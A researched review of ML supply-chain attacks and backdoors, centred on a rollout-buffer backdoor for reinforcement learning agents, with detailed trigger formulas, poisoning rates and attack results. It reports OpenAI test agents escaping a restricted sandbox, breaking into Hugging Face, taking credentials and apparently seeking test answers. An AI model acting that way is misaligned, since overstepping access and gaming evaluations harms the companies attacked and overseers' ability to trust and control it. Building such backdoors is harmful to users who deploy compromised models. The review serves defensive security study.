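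The malicious code interfered with OpenSSH, the program that handles remote logins. OpenSSH does not use XZ Utils directly, but Debian and several other distributions modify it to work with another system component that does. The attacker therefore reached a closely watched program through a dependency of a dependency. Freund had not worked out exactly what the code allowed, but he thought it probably let an attacker log in without permission or run commands. Vyas and colleagues say the flaw, CVE-2024-3094 in the public list of known vulnerabilities, enables remote code execution.

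Freund found the backdoor more or less by accident, after noticing that logins on his test systems were using too much processing power and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. A failed login took 0.81 seconds with the affected version and 0.30 seconds without it.

The XZ backdoor was a backdoor in the older sense of a secret way into a computer, and no model was involved. It somewhat resembles a backdoor in an agent, because its code stayed inactive unless several conditions held. Much of the delay that led to its discovery came from a slow search through the computer's memory. A malicious buffer, however, only has to recognise a few pixels and change a stored number, which would probably add too little time for anyone to notice.

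### How SLSA and OWASP classify these weaknesses

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a security framework that lists the threats at each stage of software production, from source code to finished package. Vyas and colleagues adapt it to deep reinforcement learning. In their version, a developer obtains code or a checkpoint from a public source, adds components such as libraries and wrappers, trains the agent, packages the weights and deploys them. Training replaces the build stage, which turns source code into a working program in ordinary software.

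An attacker without access to the user's training run could still compromise the choice of a model, the choice of components, or the packaging of the finished agent. AIJacking affects the choice of a model, while torchtriton entered through a component. XZ Utils is harder to place because the entry point depends partly on whose supply chain is being discussed. For a Debian user it was a bad component, but for the XZ project the attack began with someone who could edit the source and prepare releases.

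The other framework comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes lists of common security risks. Vyas and colleagues put AIJacking under ML06:2023, the supply-chain attack category in OWASP's machine learning list. They put torchtriton under A06:2021, "Vulnerable and Outdated Components", in OWASP's web application list. The second category fits poorly because the victims had installed the newest version available, and the package was deliberately harmful, not accidentally flawed.

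These classifications sort attacks by how harmful code reaches a user, so a package that steals passwords and a package that changes rewards would fall in the same category if both arrived in the same way. The classifications therefore support the first half of Vyas and colleagues' claim, that generic weaknesses were on record, but they can't show whether anyone had studied what a particular reinforcement learning component could do to an agent.

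### Unsafe model files and fake models

PyTorch has traditionally saved model checkpoints with pickle, a Python format that can include instructions for the computer to carry out when it opens the file. Loading a downloaded agent may therefore run an attacker's program. Hive Security's *HuggingFace AI Supply Chain Attacks 2026* recommends loading files in a mode that accepts only weights or, better, using safetensors, a format that can't run code. These measures protect the computer, but they don't help against a backdoor in the weights themselves, which are ordinary numbers and load normally.

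Attackers have also exploited the reputation of well-known developers. In spring 2026 someone put a repository on Hugging Face that imitated OpenAI Privacy Filter, a tool for removing private information from data, and contained a program that stole data from users' computers. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) reports an estimate by the security company HiddenLayer that about 244,000 users downloaded and ran the malicious content.

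The size of this incident is uncertain. CipherWatch reports that the repository was online for about 36 hours, while *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Hugging Face Attack* reports 18. The number of victims may also be much lower than the number of downloads, because one person or automated system can download the same file many times. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Hugging Face Attack* also describes six related uploads that imitated other popular models and used the same method. It reports that the stolen data included browser sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and saved passwords, and gives no evidence that the attackers were interested in how a model behaved.

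Liu and colleagues say that security audits found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 40% of externally sourced models, citing a 2023 study by Kathikar and colleagues. Such vulnerabilities are usually honest mistakes that an attacker could use, so this figure doesn't measure the share of models that are malicious. It also predates the incidents of 2026 and is not specific to reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues add that people have downloaded pre-trained models from Hugging Face more than 2.6 billion times, which suggests how many users a bad model could reach but not how many bad models there are. Scanning for harmful code could not establish how many agents are backdoored, since their files may contain none.

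### Ray clusters and reinforcement learning libraries

The incidents closest to reinforcement learning involve Ray, open-source software that spreads work over many computers and includes RLlib, one of the main reinforcement learning libraries. By design, Ray accepts jobs without a password, so anyone who can reach a Ray cluster over the network can run programs on it. Security databases list this as CVE-2023-48022. Ray's maintainers dispute that it is a flaw, because they intend Ray for closed networks and expect users to protect it themselves.

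*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes two waves of attacks on clusters that their owners had left open to the internet. Oligo, the security company that employs Lumelsky and Elbaz, revealed the earlier wave in March 2024. In that wave, intruders mined cryptocurrency on the clusters and stole passwords and data. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, also records the theft of computing power and the exposure of sensitive data.

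The later wave became known in November 2025 and may have begun in September 2024. The attackers used only about 60% of a machine's processors to make the owner less likely to notice, hid their use of graphics processors from Ray's monitoring, and shut down rival groups' mining programs. Lumelsky and Elbaz give the number of exposed Ray servers as more than 200,000 in one place and more than 230,000 in another, compared with a few thousand at the time of the earlier research. Some of these servers are decoys set up to attract attackers, and only a portion are confirmed as vulnerable or compromised.

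The Ray attacks did not involve a tampered package, so they are not supply-chain attacks in the strict sense, but they bear on which backdoor attacks are realistic. Vyas and colleagues call attacks that need access to the training system, such as SleeperNets and Q-Incept, "highly impractical beyond academic settings". The Ray attacks weaken that objection, since strangers did gain control of many clusters used for AI work. Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker with access to the training system would not need a backdoor. The Ray attacks are consistent with this argument, because the intruders took computing power and data directly, and neither account of the attacks mentions any tampering with training.

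The Ray entry concerns its job-submission system, not RLlib's learning algorithms. Stable-Baselines3, NVIDIA's robot-training framework Isaac Lab, and TRL, a library for training language models with reinforcement learning, all use PyTorch, so a compromised PyTorch release could reach their users even if nobody had touched the libraries themselves. A lack of security advisories for a reinforcement learning library would therefore be weak evidence that its users were safe. Advisories also record only what somebody has noticed, and a small change to the stored rewards might go unnoticed.

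### Python packages taken over in 2026

Most malicious packages on PyPI are new and rely on a misspelt name or a persuasive message to attract users, but in spring 2026 attackers added malware to packages that people already used. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes two examples: LiteLLM, which gives programs a single way to use many language models, and Telnyx. The attackers compromised Trivy, a security tool, and then obtained the credentials needed to publish new versions of the packages. The malware ran during installation, collected passwords and keys, and sent them to the attackers, who could use them to take over further packages.

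Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* attributes the LiteLLM attack of 24 March to TeamPCP, a criminal group. Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, was the first to warn of it, after the malware disrupted his own computer. The malicious versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, and users downloaded them more than 119,000 times. The malicious Telnyx versions were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

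LiteLLM's download figures show how quickly a component can spread. LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 258,000 times in 152 minutes. Installations of the malicious versions came to about 46% of that number. PyPI concludes that between 40% and 50% of installations did not pin a version and took the latest one. Automated systems that no one was watching probably made many of these installations.

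PyPI suggests that users wait a few days before installing a new version. A three-day delay would have avoided both attacks, because other people found the malware within hours. A delay would offer less protection against a component-level backdoor. People noticed the LiteLLM malware because it disrupted a computer, but a backdoor in an agent could easily go unnoticed for more than three days.

Another attack compromised PyTorch Lightning, which organises the training loop, the repeated cycle in which a network processes data and updates its weights. On 30 April 2026, attackers who had taken over the publisher's account released two malicious versions, according to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published*. The code collected developers' credentials and published infected versions of packages. OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package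 Versions* (2026) rates the severity at 9.8 out of 10, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026) describes functions "consistent with a credential harvesting mechanism".

This incident came the closest of these to a component-level backdoor in the narrow sense. The attackers controlled a library that handles other people's training data and weight updates, so they could have changed what models learned, but the reported code targeted credentials.

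### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which raised the possibility that the agents had altered models other people would later download. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that its models were responsible.

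OpenAI had restricted the agents' internet access for a test of how well they could find and exploit software flaws. The agents got out through an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores and distributes software packages. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, "An allowed dependency became an Internet path." On 11 July, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems through a malicious dataset, which ran code on the server that processed it. From there they collected credentials and moved into other internal systems.

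Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). The company also checked its published packages and container images and found them clean. Later that month it published a more detailed report, whose summary Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. According to the summary, the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with the test's problems and solutions, but no other public models, datasets or packages were affected. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to obtain the answers.

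The available evidence suggests that the intrusion did not alter any hosted model. That evidence comes mainly from the affected company, which worked with outside specialists and reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the records it could recover. The agents also moved into the systems that manage the company's source code. The investigation found no harmful change to what users download, but the agents may still have had the access to make one.

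### What the payloads changed

None of the reports on these incidents describes a payload that altered a model's training or its weights. The incidents are better evidence that attackers can deliver a malicious component than that anyone has used one to plant a backdoor in an agent. Such backdoors may be missing from the record, because one that works as intended gives victims no reason to investigate, unlike stolen passwords or slow computers.

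| Case | What the attacker controlled | How it reached users or systems | Did the payload change what a model learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, 2022 | A package with the same name as a PyTorch dependency | Installation of the nightly version | No, it stole files and credentials |
| AIJacking, 2023 | An old account name on Hugging Face | Code that still used the old name | No harmful payload, though the method could deliver altered weights |
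| XZ Utils, 2024 | The project's source files and releases | Linux distributions, mostly pre-release editions | No, it interfered with remote logins and probably allowed unauthorised access |
| Ray, 2024 and 2025 | Clusters open to the internet | Jobs submitted without a password | None reported, the attackers mined cryptocurrency and stole data |
| LiteLLM and Telnyx, 2026 | Credentials for publishing the packages | Installation of a new version | None reported, the malware stole credentials |
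| PyTorch Lightning, 2026 | The publisher's account | Installation of a new version | None reported, the malware stole credentials and spread to other packages |
| Fake OpenAI tool, 2026 | A repository that imitated a known developer | Downloads from Hugging Face | None reported, the program stole data |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | Parts of the company's internal systems | A malicious dataset that ran code on a server | No evidence of changes to hosted models, the agents ran commands and took credentials |

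## Earlier component-level backdoors in image classifiers and other supervised models

Supervised learning trains a network on examples with known answers, such as photographs labelled "frog" or "car". Between 2020 and 2022, researchers put backdoors into the code that defines a network, the code that measures its errors, the code that orders the training examples, and the compiler that prepares the finished network for use. Vyas and colleagues took the assumptions for TrojanentRL, their rollout buffer attack, from work on backdoors in network definitions. Their other attack, InfrectroRL, follows earlier methods for editing the weights of a finished model.

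### Backdoors in the definition of a network

A network's architecture is its layers and the connections between them. A backdoor in the weights disappears if the user retrains the network from scratch. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, put a backdoor in the architecture instead. A developer who copies the network's definition from a public site also copies the backdoor, which remains even after training on private data.

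The researchers modified AlexNet, an image classifier. Its early layers pick out features of the image, a pooling layer shrinks the result, and the final layers choose a class. The researchers added a connection that carries the original image straight to the pooling layer, where a fixed formula checks for a 3-by-3-pixel checkerboard. The formula adds almost nothing to the layer's output unless the checkerboard is present, in which case it adds a number so large that the final layers can no longer use the information from the image.

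The attacker needs the direct connection because the victim will choose the weights. Once an image has passed through layers with unknown weights, the attacker can't predict what a checkerboard will look like. The formula itself has no weights, so training can't change it. It is roughly

A = avgpool((e^img − 1)¹⁰) × avgpool((e^−img − 1)¹⁰)

Pixel values run from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and avgpool averages over a small patch. A white pixel contributes about 224 to the first factor and 0.01 to the second, and a black pixel does the reverse. The product of the two factors is therefore about 2 for an all-white patch and about 12,400 for a checkerboard of five white and four black pixels.

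The researchers first tested the backdoor on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. A normal network classified 81.4% of images correctly, or 77.8% with the checkerboard added. The backdoored network scored 80.2% without the checkerboard and 10.0% with it, which is no better than guessing. These are the best results from 50 training runs, so they show what an attacker could achieve by training many networks and keeping the best, rather than a typical result.

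The main experiment tested whether the backdoor survived retraining. The researchers discarded the trained weights and trained the network again on photographs of faces. For comparison, they did the same with two networks that had backdoors in their weights, one from poisoned training images and the other from direct editing. Neither of those backdoors had any measurable effect after retraining. The architectural backdoor still reduced accuracy to chance when the trigger was present, and one retrained network identified every face with a checkerboard as Will Smith. The architectural backdoor also caused a modest loss in ordinary accuracy.

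With this design, the attacker can't choose which wrong answer the network gives, because the formula treats all classes alike. The network may also learn to cancel the detector's effect if the detector responds to ordinary images during training. The researchers tried to find backdoored architectures by automatic search, but a few rounds of fine-tuning (further training on new data) removed almost all of these backdoors. They also note that a defender could reject designs with a direct connection from the input to the output.

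Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, overcame the main limits on the attacker. They built the detector from logic gates, which they made out of ordinary network operations without weights. Such a detector can recognise any pattern the attacker chooses. Let d(x) be 1 when the trigger is present in the input x and 0 otherwise, and let f(x) be the network's normal output. One version of the backdoor changes the output to

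f(x) × (1 − d(x))

When the trigger is present, the output is zero whatever the weights are. The gradient used to update the weights is also zero, so further training on triggered images can't make the network resistant to the trigger. Other versions raise the score of a class the attacker has chosen.

Langford and colleagues describe 12 types of architectural backdoor, which differ in how they detect the trigger, how the signal travels through the network, and whether the attacker can choose the answer. All 12 succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 with no loss of ordinary accuracy. These perfect scores are less surprising given that a fixed logical rule gives the same result every time and every experiment used the checkerboard trigger. A more informative result is that backdoored and normal networks trained from the same random starting point ended up with identical weights, so a defender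 who inspected only the weights would not have found the backdoor.

The median backdoor needed nine extra lines of code and slowed the network by 5.4%. One type made it more than a hundred times slower, which a user would notice.

### Whether people notice the change

Langford and colleagues also asked 11 people from a university computer science department, mostly undergraduates and doctoral students, to look at network definitions. In the first part of the study, participants chose which network they preferred from each pair, and they picked the backdoored one in 12 of 36 comparisons. This is weak evidence about backdoors, because the two networks in each pair had different architectures and participants chose mainly on simplicity, coding style and familiarity.

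In the second, more useful part, the researchers warned participants about architectural backdoors and gave them two minutes with each network. Participants found the backdoor in 37% of the 30 viewings of backdoored networks. The paper also gives the result as 10 out of 55, but that total includes 25 viewings of clean networks. Two of the six backdoored networks accounted for most of the successes, so detection depended heavily on how the attacker had written the code. Participants also wrongly suspected a backdoor in 10 of the 25 viewings of clean networks.

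Langford and colleagues describe these results as anecdotal. Two minutes is little time to review a definition that may be hundreds of lines long. They also gave the six backdoored networks to two chatbots in January 2024. Bard found many of the backdoors but often flagged harmless code, while GPT-3.5 found none. Both models are now obsolete, so the test is weak evidence of what automated review could find today.

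In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study with 14 practitioners, ten of them doctoral students. Each participant compared clean and backdoored versions of the same file, which makes the preferences easier to interpret. After 15 minutes, eight preferred the backdoored version of one model and ten preferred the backdoored version of the other. Nobody raised a security concern. The researchers then told participants there might be a backdoor and gave them five more minutes. One person found the backdoor in the first model, and nobody found the one in the second.

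These participants had an advantage over a real user, who would first have to work out which file to inspect. The two studies give some support to Vyas and colleagues' assumption that users would overlook malicious code in a component. But both are small, and neither asked people to review a buffer or any other code used only in training.

### Tampering with loss code, data order and compilers

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's answers are, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the code that computes this number. During training, the malicious code makes triggered examples and computes a second loss, which measures how far the network is from giving the attacker's answers. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020), a survey, explains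 that the code then combines the two losses into one:

L = a × L_main + b × L_backdoor

Suppose the main loss is 0.4, the backdoor loss is 2.0, and their weights, a and b, are both one half. The code returns 1.2, and the optimiser reduces this total by training the network on both tasks. The attack adjusts the weights so that the network does well on both.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack blind because the attacker can't change the training data, watch the code run or obtain the finished model. They used it to plant backdoors, including some triggered by a single pixel, in classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. According to the survey, ordinary tests of the code would miss the attack because the malicious loss preserves normal training behaviour.

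This attack is a component-level backdoor in the narrow sense. TrojanentRL works much more like it than like the architectural backdoors that Vyas and colleagues say they adapted. Both attacks corrupt the weights through code used only in training, and this one appeared five years earlier. Vyas and colleagues' claim that component backdoors were unexplored therefore depends on being limited to reinforcement learning.

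An attacker can also leave every training example unchanged and alter only their order. Training normally processes a dataset in small random batches, and each batch pushes the weights in a slightly different direction. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) arranged genuine examples so that their combined effect imitated training on triggered ones. The compromised component is the code that selects the batches, which few users would think of as dangerous.

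This attack is much less reliable than the others. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) lists its average success rate as 45.1%, with a range of 16.2% to 91.0%. Changing the order is more effective for sabotage than for planting a backdoor. In one experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, it lowered a classifier's accuracy by about 80 percentage points.

ImpNet is an attack through the compiler, which translates a finished network into instructions for a particular machine. A malicious compiler inserts a trigger detector during this translation, so the original architecture and weights are clean. Clifford and colleagues report a success rate of 100% on both image and text models, with no loss of accuracy. In a compiled language model they examined, the backdoor had added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000 lines without changing the program's overall structure. They consider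 detection from the compiled model generally infeasible unless the defender already knows exactly what the attack looks like.

By early 2024, supervised learning researchers had studied backdoors in much of the pipeline, one part at a time. Langford and colleagues cite work on backdoors in quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, in the routines that crop or rotate training images, and in hardware.

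| What the attacker supplies | Where the backdoor ends up | What happens if the user retrains from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Network definition | The architecture | The backdoor remains |
| Loss code | The weights | The same code plants the backdoor again |
| Code that orders the data | The weights | The same code may plant the backdoor again |
| Compiler | The compiled program | The compiler adds the backdoor to the new model |
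| Finished weights | The weights | The backdoor disappears |

### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who has a trained model can add a backdoor without further training. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, changed the weights of trained networks directly and achieved attack success rates above 96% across four datasets and four architectures. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) is one of the sources for InfrectroRL, which Vyas and colleagues describe as needing no training, validation or test data.

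Hong and colleagues say that their backdoors evade many detection and removal methods. But when Bober-Irizar and colleagues planted one of these handcrafted backdoors in a classifier of German traffic signs and fine-tuned the network on Belgian signs, the backdoor disappeared after a single pass through the new data. A backdoor from poisoned images faded slowly, and the architectural backdoor remained. This was only one kind of fine-tuning, and a handcrafted backdoor might last longer if the new task were closer to the old one.

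More recent work on language models suggests that fine-tuning often weakens backdoors in weights without removing them. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that existing attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning. The paper's attack, P-Trojan, uses a trigger chosen so that training on the user's clean data tends to reinforce the backdoor. BadRL adjusts its trigger for a similar reason.

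*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates when the input reaches a certain length. After the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of classifying news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model scored 91.55% on the news task, compared with 91.68% for a model that never had a backdoor, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the backdoor.

### Architectural backdoors in 2025 and 2026

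Early architectural backdoors made classifiers give wrong labels, while recent ones can control what a generative model writes or draws. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) applies them to services that process several users' requests together in a batch. The backdoor breaks the separation between requests, so an attacker who submits one can steal another user's data or influence the answer that user receives.

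Briglia and colleagues attacked vision-language models, which work with both images and text. Their backdoor adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activations when the trigger is present:

φ̃(x) = φ(x) + s × T(x)

Here φ(x) is the normal activation at one layer, T(x) is about 1 if the text contains the trigger and about 0 otherwise, and s is the steering vector. To calculate s, the attacker runs the model on prompts that produce the desired behaviour and prompts that don't, and takes the difference between the two sets' average activations. For a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests, 32 pairs of prompts were enough.

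With the trigger present, the two question-answering models refused between 98.7% and 100% of the time. A different steering vector made them describe harmful images as harmless in every test. The results for image generators varied more. Given ordinary captions, FLUX-1 produced images that an automatic checker classed as violent 91.4% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the older Stable Diffusion 2.1.

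In an image-search task, the backdoor raised the share of top results showing women from 15.2% to 65.1%. But the share of searches that returned the correct image first fell from 34.8% to 11.7%, so a user might notice that something was wrong.

These tests may not be realistic. Several of the attacks on question answering used the word "image" as the trigger, which people would often use when asking about a picture. Ordinary questions would probably expose such a backdoor quickly, although an attacker could choose a rarer word.

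The delivery method also gives the attacker more access than the attack needs. One route requires the user to let a downloaded model run its own code, and an attacker with that permission could steal passwords instead. In the 2023 conference version of their paper, Bober-Irizar and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker, who can supply only a network definition made of standard parts and can't run other code on the user's computer. Their backdoor would therefore work even with file formats that prevent harmful programs from running.

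### What carries over to reinforcement learning

An agent's policy is a neural network, so an architectural backdoor should work there with little modification. A detector in the network could check each observation for the trigger and force the target action regardless of what the agent had learned, and the attacker wouldn't need to change any rewards. Vyas and colleagues instead put the malicious code in the buffer used during training. They argue that this makes the backdoor more durable, since a user who replaces the network's architecture would remove an architectural backdoor but might keep the same buffer.

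But a buffer backdoor, unlike an architectural one, disappears if the user retrains from scratch with a clean buffer.

The attack on loss code is harder to reproduce through rewards. In a classifier, the malicious code can give a triggered image a false label, which specifies the exact output the network should learn. A reward only scores the action the agent took, and later rewards can outweigh it, as happened with the fixed-reward attacks in Highway Merge. Malicious loss code in a reinforcement learning library might avoid this problem by favouring the target action directly.

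Attacks on data order depend on a fixed dataset, and in PPO an attacker can rearrange only the small set of steps in the short rollout buffer. Off-policy algorithms are probably more exposed, because their code must choose which parts of a much larger replay buffer the agent learns from.

Mistakes by a trigger detector could also have wider effects in an agent than in a classifier, because an agent produces its own data. If an architectural detector responds to an ordinary image during training, it spoils one prediction in a classifier but can change all the data an agent learns from afterwards.

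The same difference affects how much harm a backdoor does once the model is in use. If the trigger appears in 1% of a classifier's images, accuracy can fall by at most one percentage point. A self-driving agent that sees the trigger for 1% of a journey may crash and not finish it. In a forgiving game such as Breakout, an equally brief trigger might do no harm.

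## The rollout buffer attack, and how it differs from tampering with a finished model

Vyas and colleagues presented two backdoor attacks at the AAAI conference in Singapore in January 2026. TrojanentRL is a malicious rollout buffer that the user installs before training an agent, while InfrectroRL edits an agent's weights after training. Only TrojanentRL is a component-level backdoor in the narrow sense, and Vyas and colleagues meant it to fill the gap they had described.

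### The user and the attacker

Vyas and colleagues consider a user who picks an architecture from a leaderboard or the literature, copies a reference implementation, installs the libraries it needs, and runs a training script with few changes. The attacker does not access this user's training run. One option, used by TrojanentRL, is to add malicious code to a library, an environment wrapper or a preprocessing routine, so that every agent trained with it acquires the backdoor. InfrectroRL suits an attacker who downloads a good agent from a site such as Hugging Face, adds a backdoor, and uploads the result under a similar name.

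In the thesis, Vyas explains that a company might use such an agent because training a strong one is expensive, and small firms often can't afford it. The company would probably test the agent before deploying it, but an agent with a backdoor that preserves clean performance would pass ordinary tests.

### How a buffer plants a backdoor

TrojanentRL replaces the rollout buffer with one that works normally on almost every step. On a few steps, the stored observation contains the trigger, a small white patch in a corner of the image, and the malicious code changes the stored data to favour the target action. Ordinary training then makes that action more likely when the patch is present.

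The attack leaves the user's script, the algorithm and the network's architecture unchanged. Vyas and colleagues write the resulting model as M(Arch, θ_b), an ordinary architecture with backdoored weights. The buffer isn't used after training, so deleting it then would not remove the backdoor.

The attack needs few altered steps. Each agent trained for 80 million steps, with a poisoning rate of 0.020% in Pong and 0.025% in the other five games:

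- 80,000,000 × 0.00020 = 16,000 altered steps
- 80,000,000 × 0.00025 = 20,000 altered steps

This is one step in 5,000 for Pong and one in 4,000 for the others. The agents trained on 32 copies of the game at once, so the malicious code altered 500 to 625 of the 2.5 million steps from each copy.

The main text of Vyas's thesis describes a different experiment from the paper's. Vyas gives 20 million steps and a poisoning rate of 0.0003, or 6,000 altered steps if the rate is a fraction. The main text specifies PPO with a learning rate of 0.00025, whereas the paper cites a 2017 actor-critic algorithm and gives a learning rate of 0.0224. The thesis's appendix repeats the paper's settings. The paper and thesis report identical TrojanentRL results for the four games they share, so one of the two descriptions probably does not match the agents that produced those results.

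### Which data the buffer changes

It is also unclear what the malicious buffer alters. Vyas and colleagues say in their main text that it changes rewards and observations "rather than directly altering actions or gradients", but their table comparing attacks marks observations, actions and rewards as modified. The caption to their diagram of the buffer mentions observations and actions but not rewards.

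The thesis is unclear about whether the attack overrides the agent's actions. Vyas says in one place that the result resembles the weak version of TrojDRL, which leaves the actions unchanged, and in another that the experiments followed the strong version, which overrides them.

The difference affects how well the attack should work. If the attacker changes only the observations and rewards in the buffer, later rewards may outweigh the false ones. Changing the stored actions as well could avoid this, as it does in Q-Incept. Vyas and colleagues also do not give the size of the false rewards. Another researcher would have to guess these details to repeat the experiment, and a poor result in one game could reflect the choice of false data rather than a limit of buffer attacks.

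It is also unclear how the trigger gets into the training data. Vyas and colleagues describe a detector in the buffer that acts when it finds the white patch. But this attacker has no access to the user's game and so can't make a patch appear there, and ordinary play would rarely produce one in the right place. In their appendix, the attacker instead adds the patch to the observation. If the malicious buffer does this, the same code can also change the reward, which makes the detector unnecessary. The fixed poisoning rates fit this version better, since the rate would otherwise depend on how often the patch appeared naturally.

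### Results in six Atari games

Vyas and colleagues evaluated each attack over 150 episodes per game. Each cell below gives clean performance, the drop in return when the trigger was present, and the attack success rate, all as percentages.

| Game | TrojDRL | BadRL | TrojanentRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 98.7 / 87.8 / 98.9 | 99.7 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 97.2 |
| Breakout | 94.9 / 53.1 / 26.9 | 95.4 / 95.4 / 89.9 | 97.8 / 40.8 / 29.9 |
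| Q*bert | 78.0 / 75.4 / 32.9 | 75.6 / 74.4 / 49.8 | 89.5 / 70.9 / 31.3 |
| Space Invaders | 95.5 / 72.6 / 26.8 | 78.7 / 95.7 / 99.8 | 98.0 / 77.9 / 23.5 |
| Seaquest | 76.2 / 97.8 / 99.5 | 92.3 / 95.2 / 100 | 75.8 / 98.7 / 96.7 |
| Beam Rider | 90.0 / 93.5 / 100 | 95.2 / 80.4 / 100 | 91.3 / 92.2 / 100 |

Averaged over the six games, TrojanentRL has a success rate of 63.1% and TrojDRL 64.1%, and both lower the return by about 80%. One would expect such similar results if both attacks feed similar false data to the learning algorithm. The experiment's most useful finding is that moving the attack into a buffer does not seem to weaken it.

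Vyas and colleagues describe TrojanentRL's results as comparable or superior to TrojDRL's and attribute the improvement mainly to TrojanentRL's trigger detector. Yet TrojanentRL has the higher success rate only in Breakout, by three points. It ties in Beam Rider and is slightly behind in the other four games. They also report no results for the attack without the detector, so there is no way to tell what the detector contributed.

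BadRL has a much higher average success rate, 89.9%, mostly because of the difference in Breakout and Space Invaders. TrojanentRL keeps more of the normal score than BadRL in four of the six games, but in Seaquest its agent loses about a quarter of the normal score, which a careful user might notice.

The success rates in Breakout, Q*bert and Space Invaders are so low that the agent may not have learned the target action at all. An agent choosing at random would take each action 25% of the time in Breakout and about 17% of the time in the other two games, which usually have six actions. TrojanentRL's rates are only 5 to 15 percentage points higher. A normal agent may also take some actions far more often than others, and Vyas and colleagues do not report how often it took the target action, so even these small margins may not be due to the backdoor.

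The Breakout result is hard to explain by too few altered steps, because Kiourti and colleagues found that TrojDRL could work with only 0.025% of the training data poisoned. The false rewards, the target action or some detail of the code may have differed, but Vyas and colleagues give too little information to say which.

In the thesis, Vyas argues that the success rate is a poor measure for agents, and says he included it because a reviewer asked for it. One wrong action can crash a car, so a backdoor may do great harm while rarely producing the target action. He adds that an agent is easier to catch afterwards if it keeps repeating one action, so a low success rate may suit the attacker.

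The argument is right about harm, but it doesn't support the claim that the attack makes the agent do something the attacker chose. In Breakout, the trigger reduced the agent's score by 40.8%, but the agent took the target action only slightly more often than chance. This looks more like general disruption. Vyas and colleagues also do not report how a normal agent plays with the patch on screen, a control that would help show whether a backdoor caused the disruption.

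They also report no variation across training runs. The 150 episodes measure one trained agent quite precisely, since Vyas estimates that they usually total more than 150,000 steps. But they don't show whether a second agent, trained the same way from a different random start, would behave similarly. Q-Incept's results in Pacman varied widely from run to run, so differences of two or three points between TrojanentRL and TrojDRL could easily be luck.

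The thesis also reports different drops in return for TrojDRL than the paper does. The thesis gives 3.13% in Breakout, 5.35% in Q*bert and 32.63% in Space Invaders, while the paper gives 53.13%, 75.35% and 72.63%. Each pair differs only in the first digit, so these are probably typing errors, but they change the comparison in Breakout. TrojanentRL does far more damage there than TrojDRL by the thesis's figure, and less by the paper's.

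### Whether the backdoor survives retraining

In their abstract, Vyas and colleagues describe TrojanentRL as a backdoor that "survives full model retraining". This is true only if the user retrains with the same malicious buffer, which then plants a new backdoor.

Vyas and colleagues state this condition in the body of the paper, where they say that TrojanentRL is "robust against all DRL backdoor defenses" that rely on retraining or fine-tuning, provided that the defender uses the same codebase. Many users would, because they have no reason to suspect the buffer. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and it shows that the attack has a real advantage over a backdoor that exists only in the weights.

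However, the claim rests on this reasoning alone, because Vyas and colleagues do not report retraining an agent, with or without the malicious buffer. The amount of retraining could also matter. If a defender fine-tuned an agent for one million steps, a poisoning rate of 0.025% would alter only 250 steps, compared with 20,000 in the original training. This might be enough to maintain an existing backdoor but not to restore one that the defence had removed.

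Ordinary changes to a project could also end the attack. A user might install a newer version of the library, or switch to an off-policy algorithm that doesn't use a rollout buffer.

### In what sense the attacker needs less access

Vyas and colleagues say that their attacks work with "significantly reduced adversarial privileges". For TrojanentRL, this is true of the access the attacker needs beforehand. SleeperNets and Q-Incept assume an intruder, whereas the TrojanentRL attacker only has to get someone to install a malicious buffer, much as attackers got people to install malicious torchtriton and LiteLLM packages.

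Once the user installs the buffer, the attacker's code has the same rights as the training script. Python puts no barrier between a library and the program that imports it, so the malicious code can usually read the user's files, open network connections and change the agent's weights directly. The torchtriton program used such rights to steal keys, while TrojanentRL uses them only to change stored data. The attacker's access is therefore "reduced" only until the user installs the buffer.

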